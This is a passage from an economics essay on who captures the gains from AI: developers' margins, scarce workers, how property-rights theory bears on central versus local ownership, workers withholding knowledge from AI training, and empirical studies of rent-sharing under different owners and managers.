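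Customers also gained, though much less than in the farm story. Price reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, a cut of a little over 3%. Nolan suggests that cheaper competing models may have forced these reductions. Large customers probably received most of the discounts, since they negotiate contracts. By Sacra's figures, about 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 a year brought in 74% of revenue, while some 40 million smaller ones paid an average of about $230 a year.

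So in 2026 this supplier was passing much of its income on to its own suppliers and some of it back to customers. But it was not as unprofitable as its operating loss suggests, because that loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, the company had a margin of 15%. Some of its spending also went to things other than serving its current customers. Anthropic is reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, which makes sense only if investors expect far larger profits later.

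The developer's accounts cannot show what fraction of the productivity gain it collects, because nobody has measured what its customers gained. If a customer pays 20,000 for a system that adds 120,000 of output, the developer collects a sixth of the gain, but its revenue would rise by the same 20,000 if the system added nothing.

Low profits now are also weak evidence about later profits. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, compare an economy in which many firms supply AI with one that has a single supplier. The monopolist charges more, which slows adoption and protects some workers from being replaced. At first, its profit grows more slowly than the losses of the workers AI can replace, but the profit overtakes those losses as AI improves. If developers end up with little competition, their initially small share of the gains could grow.

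### Scarce workers

Jackson and Kanik also show what happens to workers when only scarcity matters. They divide workers into three groups: those whose tasks AI can do, such as clerks and routine programmers; those who build AI and whom it cannot replace, such as research engineers; and those whom AI helps but who do not build it, such as doctors. In the competitive version, firms make no profit beyond their costs, so the whole gain goes to wages and it makes no difference who owns the firms.

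As in Freeman's laws, a clerk's wage falls to the price of the AI system that does the same work. With many suppliers, that price equals the cost of making the system, which consists of wages for engineers and for workers like the clerk. While firms are still switching from people to AI, the ratio of the engineer's wage to the clerk's grows in proportion to *A*^(1/*c*), where *A* is the productivity of AI production and *c* is the engineers' share of the cost. If engineers account for half the cost, doubling *A* quadruples this ratio. The number of engineers or clerks does not affect it. Doctors' wages rise in line with total output.

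Skilled workers have also used their scarcity to gain ownership. Technology firms often give shares to staff well below senior management. According to *Shared capitalism at a crossroads* (2026), they do so to keep employees who have rare, specialised skills and could easily take tacit knowledge to a competitor. *Human Capitalists* (Eisfeldt, Falato and Xiaolan, 2021) finds that equity makes up about 40% of high-skilled workers' pay in recent years, and that counting it as labour income removes over 30% of the measured fall in labour's share.

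This is a problem for the ownership view, because the employees were already valuable when they received shares. If a study found higher pay at firms where staff held shares, researchers could easily mistake an effect of scarcity for an effect of ownership.

*Shared capitalism at a crossroads* argues that AI weakens the arrangement in two plausible futures. In one, AI displaces workers and firms depend more on capital, so the rewards go to a few people at the top. In the other, AI makes a wider range of people good at specialised work, which reduces the premium for skill. In both, employers have less reason to hand out shares widely. The argument is plausible for programmers whose work AI now does well, but it is a forecast. Jackson and Kanik's model predicts the opposite for engineers who build AI, since they become more valuable as it improves. Shares may therefore become rarer for most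 technology workers while employees of AI developers receive more.

Scarcity matters inside cooperatives too. Suppose one of the ten members is the only person who can spot the AI system's mistakes, and losing her would cost the firm 8,000. An equal split of the 10,400 gives her 1,040. A competitor might offer her several thousand more, and then the other nine would have to give up part of their shares or lose her.

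### When rivals cannot copy the gain

Rivals often copy more slowly than the competition view assumes. Within a single US manufacturing industry, the firms that use robots most can have six times the adoption rate of those that use them least, according to London Business School's *AI's impact depends on which firms adopt it*. The article, by an economist at the school, draws on a model of how automation spreads. When only the leading firms automate further, they widen their lead, keep more profit and pay workers a smaller share of income. When firms further behind automate, wages rise across the industry, because the least productive firms set the wage floor.

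Ownership does matter when a firm has market power. If the ten-person firm stays ahead of its rivals for three years, it collects 300,000 over that time, or 30,000 per member if it is a cooperative. Employees of a shareholder corporation would have to bargain for any of it, though research on valuable patents finds that firms share some of the resulting rent with staff. With a little protection from rivals, so that the price falls by 2% instead of 8%, the firm keeps 77,600 a year, more than seven times as much.

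Protection from competition can come from a patent, a brand, data nobody else has, or clients who are reluctant to switch, although large clients of law and accounting firms can still press for lower fees. Few worker cooperatives or small owner-operated businesses have much of it. A cleaning cooperative that uses AI to schedule its jobs competes with dozens of firms that can buy the same software, so its members will probably keep little of the saving. A large software company whose customers cannot easily leave may keep most of its saving for years, leaving far more to divide between its shareholders and staff.

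## The view that technology decides which kind of ownership survives

A new technology can change which firms exist. The ownership view and the competition view are about how each firm's gain is divided, and both assume a fixed mix of firms. Suppose AI lets a chain run fifty cafés better than fifty separate owners can, and the owners sell or close. Those fifty people lose both their residual claims and their residual control, even if no firm has changed how it shares its gains. Earlier technologies had similar effects in trucking and investment banking.

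The argument rests on the property rights theory of the firm, which explains who owns what by asking how ownership affects people's effort.

### What each side can fall back on

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Grossman and Hart divide contractual rights into specific rights, which a contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else. Because listing every right is expensive, it may be better for one side to buy all the residual rights over an asset, and they define ownership as that purchase. The other side loses those rights, so one firm should buy another only if control raises the productivity of its own managers by more than the loss of control lowers the productivity of the other firm's managers.

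Control affects productivity because it determines what each person can do if bargaining fails. Suppose a baker spends a year developing recipes for one particular shop. No contract could describe the recipes in advance, so she can only bargain over the extra profit once the work is done. If the bargaining fails, she can keep selling the bread there if she owns the shop, but otherwise she has to leave and has no oven to bake it in. She therefore expects a smaller share of the profit when someone else owns the shop, and puts less work into the recipes.

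Four years later, Hart and Moore extended the idea to larger groups in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*. They treat a firm as the assets its owners control. An owner can dismiss one worker and keep everything else, while an outsider can only stop dealing with the whole firm. The paper covers partnerships and worker cooperatives as special cases.

Hart and Moore also give the example, recounted in Marginal Revolution's *Oliver Hart, Nobel Laureate* (2016), of a tycoon, a boat owner and a chef who might organise a voyage. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chef can spend 90 on preparations that would make the voyage worth 200 more to the tycoon. If the boat belongs to the boat owner, all three have to agree, and an equal split gives the chef only 67, so he doesn't prepare. If the tycoon owns it, only he and the chef have to agree, so the chef gets 100 and does the work. Who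 owns the boat therefore determines whether the chef gains from preparing, even though he never owns it himself.

Holmstrom (1999), in *The Firm As A Subeconomy*, argues that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. The model implies that each asset should be owned separately, so that it can give the right person an incentive, but modern firms own nearly everything they use and their employees rarely own any of it. The theory therefore fits a baker who owns her shop better than it fits a corporation with thousands of shareholders or a cooperative in which no member owns any particular oven.

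### Two cafés and a headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, apply the theory to AI. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planners could not run an economy well because the necessary knowledge is scattered among the people on the spot. Much of it is tacit, meaning people use it but can't easily write it down. They ask what happens to Hayek's argument if AI can collect this knowledge and act on it.

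Their model has two local managers and one headquarters, such as the managers of two cafés and the chain's central office. The three first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. Finally, they divide the profit by the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that pays each party the average of what it adds.

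Each party's share is the average of what it adds when the two managers and headquarters join the business one at a time, across all six possible orders. Suppose each manager owns her café and can make 60 alone. Headquarters makes nothing alone, a manager and headquarters together make 120, and all three make 300. The two managers can't coordinate without headquarters, so together they make only 120. In three of the six orders, a manager joins before headquarters and adds 60. In one, she joins second, after headquarters, and adds 120. In the other two, she joins last and adds 180. Her average is 110, so the two managers get 220 and headquarters gets 80.

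The profit stays at 300, and only who owns what changes. If headquarters owns both cafés but needs each manager's knowledge to run her café, a manager on her own makes nothing. If headquarters also has that knowledge, it can make, say, 180 with neither manager and 240 with one of them.

| Who owns the cafés, and who has the local knowledge | Each manager | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Managers own the cafés and have the knowledge | 110 | 80 |
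| Headquarters owns the cafés, managers have the knowledge | 80 | 140 |
| Headquarters owns the cafés and has the knowledge | 30 | 240 |

With these figures, a manager loses 30 by giving up her café and another 50 when headquarters learns what she knows. She would presumably sell the café only for at least 30. But if headquarters can work out her customers' habits from the till records, it may not have to pay her anything for the other 50.

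### When coordination favours headquarters

The table leaves out effort, which is what Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mainly study. In their model nobody receives the full return on her own effort, so everyone puts in less than would be best for the three together. The better form of ownership is the one that leads to more effort where effort matters most.

Central ownership helps because the cafés affect one another. One office can buy for both and plan their menus together. It also simplifies communication, since ten cafés would need 90 links if each dealt directly with all the others, but only 10 if each dealt with headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call the gain from coordination λ (lambda). If λ is 1.5, a given effort yields one and a half times as much when headquarters directs both cafés as when it directs only one. They compare this with α (alpha), the fraction of the return on her effort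 that a manager could earn if she owned her café and had no headquarters.

Suppose an extra week of a manager's work adds 600 to profit when she and headquarters have only her café to work with. The Shapley value gives this pairing a weight of one-sixth, and gives the manager working without headquarters a weight of one-half. If headquarters owns both cafés, she gets a sixth of 600λ, or 100λ, from the pairing and nothing from working without headquarters. If she owns her café, she gets a sixth of 600, or 100, from the pairing and half of 600α, or 300α, from working without headquarters. In both cases she also gets a third of what the week adds when all three cooperate, so that part doesn't affect the comparison.

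With α at 0.2, her own café gives her 100 + 60, or 160, so central ownership gives her more only if λ is above 1.6. With α at 0.6, her café gives her 100 + 180, or 280, and λ has to be above 2.8. In general, central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when λ > 1 + 3α. By Proposition 1 in the paper, central ownership produces a higher total surplus whenever this condition holds.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés. Suppose α is 0.2 and λ is 1.5. The managers then put in slightly less effort under central ownership, because an extra week brings them 150 instead of 160, but headquarters puts in more. If its work on recipes or purchasing matters enough, the total still rises.

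The proposition concerns the total, so a manager can easily be worse off under the arrangement that produces more. The model also has no case in which the managers own headquarters together. Two managers who did so could coordinate and take 150 each of the 300. They would have to settle their disagreements by some other means, and in a group of a hundred each would receive only a hundredth of any profit from her own extra effort. Still, an argument for central control does not by itself justify ownership by outside investors.

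### What changes when knowledge can be copied

In Proposition 1, anyone who owns a café can run it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add local knowledge, and assume that a café is worth nothing to anyone without its local knowledge. If only the manager can hold that knowledge, headquarters gains nothing from owning a second café when it is dealing with a single manager, so the λ disappears from her side of the comparison. Her extra week brings 100 if headquarters owns the café and, with α at 0.2, 160 if she does. Headquarters has the same incentive either way. Under Proposition 2, which puts Hayek's argument in terms of property rights, local ownership therefore produces more when local knowledge can't be transferred, however large the gain from coordination.

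Tacit knowledge normally stays with the people who have it, but AI can turn it into codified knowledge, which others can own and copy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways this happens. Software digitises old records that were hard to search. Models learn skills from recordings of people at work, such as transcripts of the best customer-service agents. AI also finds patterns that no person knew, for example in fraud detection. Hayek thought a shopkeeper would always know more about her customers than a distant executive could, but Walmart's analysts in Arkansas now have detailed sales data from every store.

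Once knowledge can move, headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge, and the comparison between λ and 1 + 3α applies again. But codification doesn't always make central ownership better. Suppose two dental practices would gain little from coordination (λ = 1.2) and their dentists can do most of their work alone (α = 0.8). The threshold is then 3.4, well above λ, so even if AI recorded everything the dentists knew, they would have little reason to sell to a chain on these grounds.

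Where central ownership does win, local owners can lose everything they earned from knowing more. In *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy*, Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018) give the example of a wholesaler and a local retailer. Both put in effort, and at first each has knowledge the other needs, so they split the revenue equally. Technology then gives the wholesaler all of the retailer's knowledge. The wholesaler now hires her instead of bargaining with her, chooses the amount of work that suits it, and pays just enough to compensate her for her effort. The table multiplies the paper's figures by 320,000.

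| | Retailer has the knowledge | Wholesaler has the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 80,000 | 160,000 |
| Retailer's income | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Cost of the retailer's effort | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Retailer's surplus | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wholesaler's surplus | 30,000 | 80,000 |

The total surplus rises from 60,000 to 80,000, because each side had been holding back effort when it could keep only half of the result. The retailer earns the same income but works twice as much, so she has lost all her rent, in the sense used in earlier sections. The example is extreme because it assumes that the wholesaler knows everything she knows and that a contract can specify her work completely.

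A local owner can also lose without selling the business. Walmart sold $10 million of goods in Independence, Iowa, in 1985, its first full year there, but the town's total retail sales rose by only $2.1 million. Brynjolfsson and Benzell report that a dozen local businesses closed over the next four years.

### How much one headquarters can handle

Even with all the knowledge, people at headquarters can only pay attention to so much. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's third result a chain has *N* local units and headquarters can process information about only *K* of them, so it gets the coordination gain on those alone. If the managers are alike, central ownership produces more whenever

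λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, λ has to be above about 6 if headquarters can handle only 20 of them. The threshold falls to 2.4 if headquarters can handle 50, and to 1.2 if it can handle all 100. AI lowers the threshold by raising *K*. Models can read hundreds or thousands of pages at once and search far larger archives for relevant material, while Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious human reasoning runs at about 60 bits per second.

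The threshold also falls as the chain grows. When *K* equals *N*, the formula reduces to 1 + 3α for two cafés, or 2.8 when α is 0.6. For a hundred cafés and the same α, the threshold is only about 1.6. If headquarters can keep track of everything, its ownership is therefore easier to justify for a large chain than for a small one.

### Where local owners keep an advantage

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name several conditions that favour decentralisation. Some knowledge may be hard to record, such as how to read a customer's face or what to do in a case that rarely appears in the data. A local decision-maker can act without communication delays where speed matters, which is why trading firms put their software close to the exchange. Law can also limit centralisation, since competition authorities can block mergers, privacy rules can stop a company from pooling data, and licensing can require a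 doctor or an engineer to make the decision. And people may prefer a human judge or therapist regardless of what AI can do.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these exceptions to shrink as AI improves, but they concede that the transition could be long and that local decisions may work better in turbulent periods. A licensing rule protects local ownership only if it restricts who may own the firm. If the law only requires a dentist to approve each treatment, a chain can employ the dentist.

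Their evidence that centralisation has already begun comes mostly from retailing. In the 1980s the Mrs. Fields cookie chain installed a system that gave each shop instructions on when to mix dough, call in more staff and hand out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan." The share of US retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. The four largest retailers' share rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

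These figures fit the theory, but they don't isolate its mechanism. Large chains also grew because they could demand lower prices from suppliers, and nearly all of this happened before firms used generative AI. The cookie chain's system moved decisions to headquarters without changing who owned the shops. Research on information technology is more relevant. Firms that invest more heavily in it grow larger, mostly in sales and much less in staff. If AI has the same effect, the surviving firms will have fewer workers, relative to their sales, to share the gains with.

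### Goldfarb's reply

The economist Avi Goldfarb responded to an earlier version of the model in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*. He accepts that AI may centralise firms but argues that it could as easily do the opposite, because headquarters holds a lot of tacit knowledge. A franchise's central office knows about marketing and supply chains, while local work often follows a manual the company wrote years ago. If AI can copy knowledge in either direction, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage her stock as well as a chain does, and might no longer need the chain.

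In the model this would mean a higher α, since the owner could earn more on her own. If α rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain from coordination would have to reach 2.8 instead of 1.6 to guarantee that the chain was the better owner. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that headquarters' knowledge can spread outwards, but they still expect the centre to win where coordination matters a great deal. In slides for the same paper, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) grant that AI may empower the periphery as much as the centre, but add that single AI agents have been beating complicated teams of agents. Even if one agent outperforms five on a task, that is weak evidence that one owner will outperform five owners who each have such an agent.

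Goldfarb adds that AI gives individuals abilities once confined to large firms. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it on an innovation task. This gives his case limited support, because a small firm will usually compete against larger firms that also have AI. His better example is online platforms such as Shopify, which handle payments and logistics for many small sellers who still make their own business decisions. These platforms show that coordination doesn't always need common ownership. However, the platform can raise its fees and has access to the sellers' data, so it may end up in the position of the wholesaler in the example above.

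Goldfarb also argues that access to AI may spread fast. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and by late 2024 about 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI. He thinks the spread will continue if several AI developers compete and regulators allow open models, but he warns that wide access makes cyberattacks and misinformation easier.

If AI tools spread quickly, that would help small owners survive, but it wouldn't necessarily make them richer. If every restaurant has the same forecasting tool, competition leads them to pass most of the saving on to diners.

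Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted a one-person, billion-dollar company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat it as centralisation, while Goldfarb says it could equally be radical decentralisation. The two readings differ in whether they count companies or people. Such a company would be owner-operated, and thousands of them might replace one corporation. But if each did the work of a thousand employees, far fewer people would make decisions or draw an income from the work.

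### Workers who keep what they know

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat the codification of knowledge as a result of technology, but people have to supply the knowledge and may not want to. In spring 2026 Meta told thousands of its US employees that software would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes to help train AI agents, according to Fast Company's *More than a third of workers say they're hoarding expertise*.

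Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, tested how people respond when they learn about this. They recruited 1,039 full-time US workers through Prolific, a paid survey website. Each watched one of two videos, about two minutes long, on what AI can do at work. Only one video explained that AI systems can learn these skills from recordings of employees. The researchers then asked how willing people were to document their work, demonstrate their skills on camera, accept more monitoring, and hand over work-related messages and AI prompts from their personal accounts.

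Those who had seen the explanation scored 35% higher on an index of unwillingness across these questions. They also scored 19% higher on a second index, covering plans to work more slowly, do worse work or avoid monitored systems, but that difference was not statistically significant. These stated intentions may overstate what people would risk with a real employer.

To put money at stake, the researchers used the participants' other job, answering surveys. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* describes a newer draft of the paper with 971 participants. Of those who saw the explanation, 41% turned down a $10 bonus for sharing their past survey data with the researchers, compared with 25% of the others. In the 2025 draft, the effect was much smaller when the researchers asked people to share that day's answers for AI training. Those who had seen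 the explanation were only about 3% less willing, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The participants also asked for less money for a long follow-up survey when the researchers reminded them that others might do the work. People who had seen the explanation wanted $13 more than the others without the reminder, but only $4 more with it.

The model in the paper shows why it can be rational for workers to withhold knowledge. Suppose a worker produces 100,000 a year and has enough bargaining power to get 70% of it. If she leaves, the firm gets nothing from her post. Now the firm trains an AI system on its records of her work, and the system could produce 40,000 without her. Keeping her adds only 60,000, so her pay drops from 70,000 to 42,000. The firm's share rises from 30,000 to 58,000, although output hasn't changed. If she expects this, she will hide what she knows as long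 as hiding it costs her less than 28,000.

If enough people do the same, output falls now and the AI system is worse later. Cullen and colleagues show that under some conditions the firm ends up worse off than if it had no AI, and would do better to promise not to train on its workers' data. Withholding could therefore slow the shift to central ownership. How far workers can resist depends partly on who already owns the firm. US employers generally own what their staff produce on the job, and employees have few rights over the records of how they did it. A café owner controls her own records, so a chain that wants them must buy them or secure access through a franchise contract.

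About 70% of the participants the researchers asked liked the idea of a right to sell their own work data. In the model, this right solves the withholding problem but can leave workers worse off than with no AI. If ten call-centre agents have interchangeable recordings, nine sets train the system as well as ten, so the firm will pay next to nothing for any one agent's set. Yet the finished system weakens all ten agents' position in their next pay negotiation. If the agents own the recordings jointly, the firm gets none without an agreement, so they can bargain for a share of the whole gain. Both the firm and the workers then do better than they would without AI.

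A worker cooperative comes close to joint ownership by default, because the members collectively own the firm that holds the recordings. A member who teaches the system what she knows also shares in the profit from it. She still has a reason to hold back if she expects the other members to vote to cut her job afterwards. Cullen and colleagues varied what workers knew about AI training but not who owned their firms, so their experiment didn't test whether cooperative members would share their knowledge more freely.

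## Whether ownership changes how a firm divides its gains

Nobody has given the same AI system to similar firms with different owners and then tracked what everyone earned, which would be the cleanest test of the ownership view. Some economists have followed firms that received a sudden gain, such as a patent or a jump in exports, and kept the same owners. Others have followed firms whose owners or managers changed without any particular new technology. Applying this research to AI therefore means combining results from different firms, countries and decades.

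### What staff receive when a firm wins a patent

A valuable patent gives a firm a legal monopoly and can bring it rent for years. But firms that win patents may also have better staff, whom they would pay more anyway. *Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) therefore compares US firms whose first patent application was initially allowed with those whose first application was initially rejected. Among firms that applied in the same technical field and year, productivity and pay had been similar before the decision, and little about a firm predicted the outcome, so any later difference probably came from the patent.

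Most patents are worth little, so Kline and colleagues used the stock market's reaction to listed companies' patents to predict how valuable each application was. For the most valuable fifth, approval raised the firm's annual surplus (pay plus profit before interest, tax and depreciation) by about $12,400 per employee. Pay rose by about $3,700 per employee, or roughly 30 cents of each extra dollar of surplus. Low-value patents had no detectable effect on surplus or pay. This makes the result more convincing, because if successful applicants had simply been better firms, those with low-value patents should also have outperformed unsuccessful applicants.

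In the first section's example, a corporation's ten employees bargained for 30% of a gain of 100,000 and got 3,000 each. The patent study by Kline and colleagues supports the 30% but not the equal split. Workers who had been at the firm since the year of the application, and stayed, earned about $7,800 (11%) more a year. Their pay rose by 61 cents for each extra dollar of surplus per worker, or 48 cents with inventors excluded. New recruits started on the same pay as before, and their pay grew no faster afterwards. The gains went mainly to people in the top half of the firm's pay scale, and more to men than to women.

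Company officers and owners who worked in the firm also gained more than other employees. These figures count an owner who draws a salary as an employee, so part of the workers' 30 cents went to owners, who were already entitled to the firm's profits. The median firm in the sample had only 17 workers, so the owners' part may not be small.

Kline and colleagues attribute the sharing to the cost of replacing workers. They estimate that losing an established worker costs the firm about as much as a new recruit earns in a year, and that established workers get nearly three-quarters of that cost as extra pay. After a valuable patent, staff were also less likely to leave, especially the high earners who had received the largest rises. Workers didn't need shares to get the extra pay, so the study fits the scarcity view better than the ownership view. But it didn't compare firms by type of owner,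 and a cooperative with the same patent might have shared more.

An AI system that any firm can buy gives little protection from rivals, unlike a patent. It may also weaken experienced workers' bargaining position if the firm trains it on records of their work. For those workers, a forecast of 30 cents is probably too high.

### When large investors build up stakes

If owners' power affects how a firm divides its income, the division should change when a few investors in a listed company become large enough to put pressure on its managers. Falato, Kim and von Wachter (2022), in *Shareholder Power and the Decline of Labor*, tested this on US public companies from 1982 to 2015, using census records with more than seven million yearly observations of workplaces. They measured how much of each company belonged to large institutional investors, such as fund managers, and focused particularly on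 blockholders, which hold more than 5% of a company's shares. These blockholders' average combined stake roughly tripled between 1980 and 2014.

Falato and colleagues followed the same workplaces over time and found that when large investors' stake in the parent company rose by 10 percentage points, employment and total payroll fell by 2.1 to 2.5%. That alone doesn't show that the investors caused the fall, since they may choose companies that are about to shrink.

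The Chicago Fed's *Shareholder Power and Workers' Labor Market Outcomes* (2025), a summary by one of the researchers, describes a comparison of two groups of companies. In the first, blockholders' combined stake rose by more than 5 percentage points within a year. In the second, total institutional ownership rose by as much, but the new shares went to investors too small to count as blockholders. The comparison is meant to separate the effect of more powerful owners from that of new institutional money. Employment and payroll followed similar paths in the two groups for the five years beforehand. Afterwards, both fell by 2 to 2.5% in the companies with larger blockholders, relative to the others.

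Shareholders' returns rose in the same companies. Revenue per worker fell at first and was back to normal from the second year, so the shareholders' gain seems to have come from employees and not from better management. Employees' losses were larger where unions were weak and where employers had more power over local workers. Activists, and funds that hold a few large stakes for a long time, had a strong negative effect on jobs and payroll. Funds that track an index or trade frequently had a weaker and, if anything, positive effect. An index fund with 8% of a company has the same legal rights as an activist with 8%, so how an owner uses its votes seems to matter more than how many it holds.

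Payroll and employment fell by about the same percentage, so these results mostly concern the number of jobs. *The Labor Market Impact of Shareholder Power* (Falato, Gallego and colleagues, 2024) makes the same kind of comparison for individual workers, using earnings records from 23 states. It follows full-time workers who were at each company the year before the change, wherever they worked later. Over six years, the workers at companies with more powerful blockholders lost a total of about 10% of one year's earnings. For someone earning the average of $66,420, that is about $6,600, or $1,100 a year.

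The average conceals a steep gradient by rank.

| Group | Earnings lost over six years, as a share of one year's pay |
|---|---|
| Bottom third of earners | Little or nothing |
| All full-time workers | 10% |
| Top third of earners | 16% |
| Five highest earners | 43% |
| Chief executive | 63% |

The losses fell mainly on people who stayed at the company, since companies reduced their workforces by hiring fewer people, not by laying more off. High earners receive most of the rent when a firm does well, as in the patent results, and they lose most of it when the owners become stronger. This pattern makes it more likely that the lost pay was rent. However, a chief executive whose pay falls because someone has started checking it is not a good example of labour losing to capital.

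The Chicago Fed summary estimates that the growth of blockholdings explains 38% of the fall in US labour's share of income from 1980 to 2023, or about 2.6 percentage points. The 2022 paper put it at about a quarter. Both estimates could be too high because they apply the effect on a single company to the whole economy, where a worker whom one company doesn't hire can often find a job at another, possibly one with a different kind of owner. Blockholders' average stake began to fall in 2020, so if the explanation is right, labour's share should recover somewhat as long as that continues.

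These studies show that stronger owners can change how a company divides its income even when its legal form stays the same. They don't show how owners divide productivity gains, because the companies had not become more productive. Activists may also be good at picking companies whose payroll would have fallen anyway. The comparison group reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Managers who share less

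Managers of shareholder corporations don't all use their control in the same way. *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (Acemoglu, He and le Maire, 2025) studies what happens when a chief executive with a business degree takes over from one without. In US listed companies, average earnings fell by 6% within five years, relative to companies whose new chief executive had no such degree, and labour's share of the firm's income fell by 5 percentage points. In Denmark, where the data also covered private firms, earnings fell by about 3% and labour's share by about 3 percentage points. Output, investment and employment didn't grow any faster, but profits rose, with the return on assets up by about 1.6 percentage points in the United States and 1.5 in Denmark.

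Companies with high labour costs might appoint such managers in order to cut pay, so the three economists tested for this. Results were similar when they looked only at successions after a chief executive retired or, in Denmark, retired or died. They also used the fact that US boards with more MBA holders are more likely to appoint a chief executive with a business degree. Pay at companies with such boards had not followed a different trend before the old chief executive retired, and this method also gave similar results.

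Their Danish export test is closer to the AI question because it tracks how firms divide a new gain. If a firm sells pumps to Germany and German imports of pumps rise, the firm's revenue goes up for reasons that have little to do with its own staff or managers. Acemoglu and colleagues compared how managers with and without business degrees responded to such increases. Under managers without business degrees, wages rose by 1.7% for every 10% rise in value added per worker, which is roughly what the firm earns per worker after paying its suppliers. Under managers with business degrees, wages didn't rise, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out more than a small increase.

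Pay made up 65% of value added in Danish companies in 2014. At that share, a 10% increase in value added of 100 is worth 10, and a 1.7% increase in pay of 65 is worth 1.1. So even the more generous managers passed on only about 11% of the gain, compared with roughly 30% in the patent study. This gap may have nothing to do with ownership, because Danish exporters and newly innovative American firms differ in many ways.

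When exports fell, the two kinds of manager treated wages the same way, probably because cutting pay is difficult for anyone. Their attitudes affected only how they divided gains. An export boom also differs from AI in that it gives a firm more work to do, and hence more reason to keep its staff happy, while an AI system may do some of their work.

Knowing that investors own a corporation isn't enough to predict how it will divide a gain, because that also depends on who runs it and what they think their job is. This is true even if, as defenders of the ownership view could argue, managers with business degrees serve shareholders better. There is some support for that argument. After such managers arrived, US companies put more emphasis on shareholder value and lean operations in their annual reports, and investors earned about 5% more on their shares. If the defenders are right, the other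 managers had been giving away the owners' money, and a corporation run strictly for its owners would share even less than most corporations do now.

The evidence conflicts on whose pay falls most. Acemoglu and colleagues found pay cuts at all levels, somewhat larger for lower-paid workers, while stronger blockholders mainly reduced the pay of high earners. One possible reason is that activist investors target highly paid executives, whereas a new chief executive is unlikely to cut her fellow executives' pay first. Neither group of researchers tested this explanation.

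### Worker seats on German boards

Giving workers some control but no shares is another way to change how a firm makes decisions. Germany requires many companies to reserve a third of the seats on their supervisory board for workers' representatives. A reform abolished this rule for stock corporations founded after August 1994 but kept it for those founded earlier. Two otherwise similar corporations founded a few months apart could therefore have different boards for decades.

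In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) compared the two groups and found no effect of the worker seats on wages, pay differences within the firm, or labour's share of its income. To rule out a general difference between older and newer companies, they repeated the comparison on limited liability companies, which the reform didn't affect. When a firm did well, pay rose by the same amount with or without worker seats. The effects were no larger in high-rent industries, where there was most to share, or in industries where few workers had a collective agreement.

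Workers who hold a third of the board seats get information and can state their views, but shareholders' representatives can still outvote them, and the workers have no claim on the profits. The study is therefore good evidence that minority representation doesn't change how firms divide gains, but weak evidence about majority control. A cooperative is a much bigger change, because workers elect most of the board and also receive the surplus.

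The study ruled out lower investment as an explanation for the lack of effect on pay. Companies with worker seats had long-term capital stocks 40 to 50 percent larger than those without. Some economists expect owners to invest less when workers have more say, because the workers might take part of the return. Such a drop in investment could have hidden a gain in workers' bargaining power.

### When workers buy the firm

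The ownership view predicts that pay in worker cooperatives should differ from pay in other firms. Comparing the two directly is a weak test, because people who found cooperatives may differ from those who don't, so Benveniste studied worker buyouts, usually of firms in trouble. A 1985 Italian law lets employees buy the firm with their savings, severance pay and unemployment benefits, and a state agency can lend them up to twice that amount on favourable terms.

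A firm in trouble often cuts pay whoever owns it. Benveniste therefore compared the buyouts with other troubled firms that closed and reopened with mostly the same staff but kept conventional ownership. For each buyout, he chose up to five firms that had been similar three years earlier in size, hiring, earnings and broad sector. This left 26 buyouts and about 92 comparison firms, most of them manufacturers. The buyout firms were smaller, averaging 46 workers against 94 at the comparison firms, and paid less to begin with, so the study compares changes in pay rather than pay levels.

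The table shows how pay at the bought-out firms changed relative to the comparison firms, three to five years after the buyout. The percentages are converted from Benveniste's estimates, which are in logarithms.

| Position in the firm's pay scale | Weekly wage | Wage plus possible profit share |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −9.3% | −5.3% |
| High earner (90th percentile) | −14.7% | −10.1% |
| Middle earner (median) | −7.1% | −2.2% |
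| Low earner (10th percentile) | −9.8% | −5.0% |

The second column of figures is partly a guess, because Italian social security records don't show the profits cooperatives pay their members. Benveniste assumed that each firm paid out its whole profit in proportion to wages, up to 30% of a worker's pay. Many cooperatives put part of their surplus into reserves instead, so their members would have received less than the table shows.

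Even if the assumption is right, the estimate for average total pay has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true change could easily be anywhere from a fall of about 12% to a rise of about 2%. Benveniste concludes that total pay didn't change, but the figures are just as consistent with a moderate pay cut. They don't support the idea that workers earned more once they owned the firm.

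The change in the spread of pay is clearer. After the buyouts, the ratio of high earners' wages to middle earners' wages fell by 8.1%. Departures of highly paid employees can't explain this, because wages fell in the same pattern among employees who stayed. Low earners' wages fell slightly more than the median wage, although that estimate is imprecise. So the money high earners gave up doesn't seem to have gone to the lowest paid, and some of it may have kept the firms in business.

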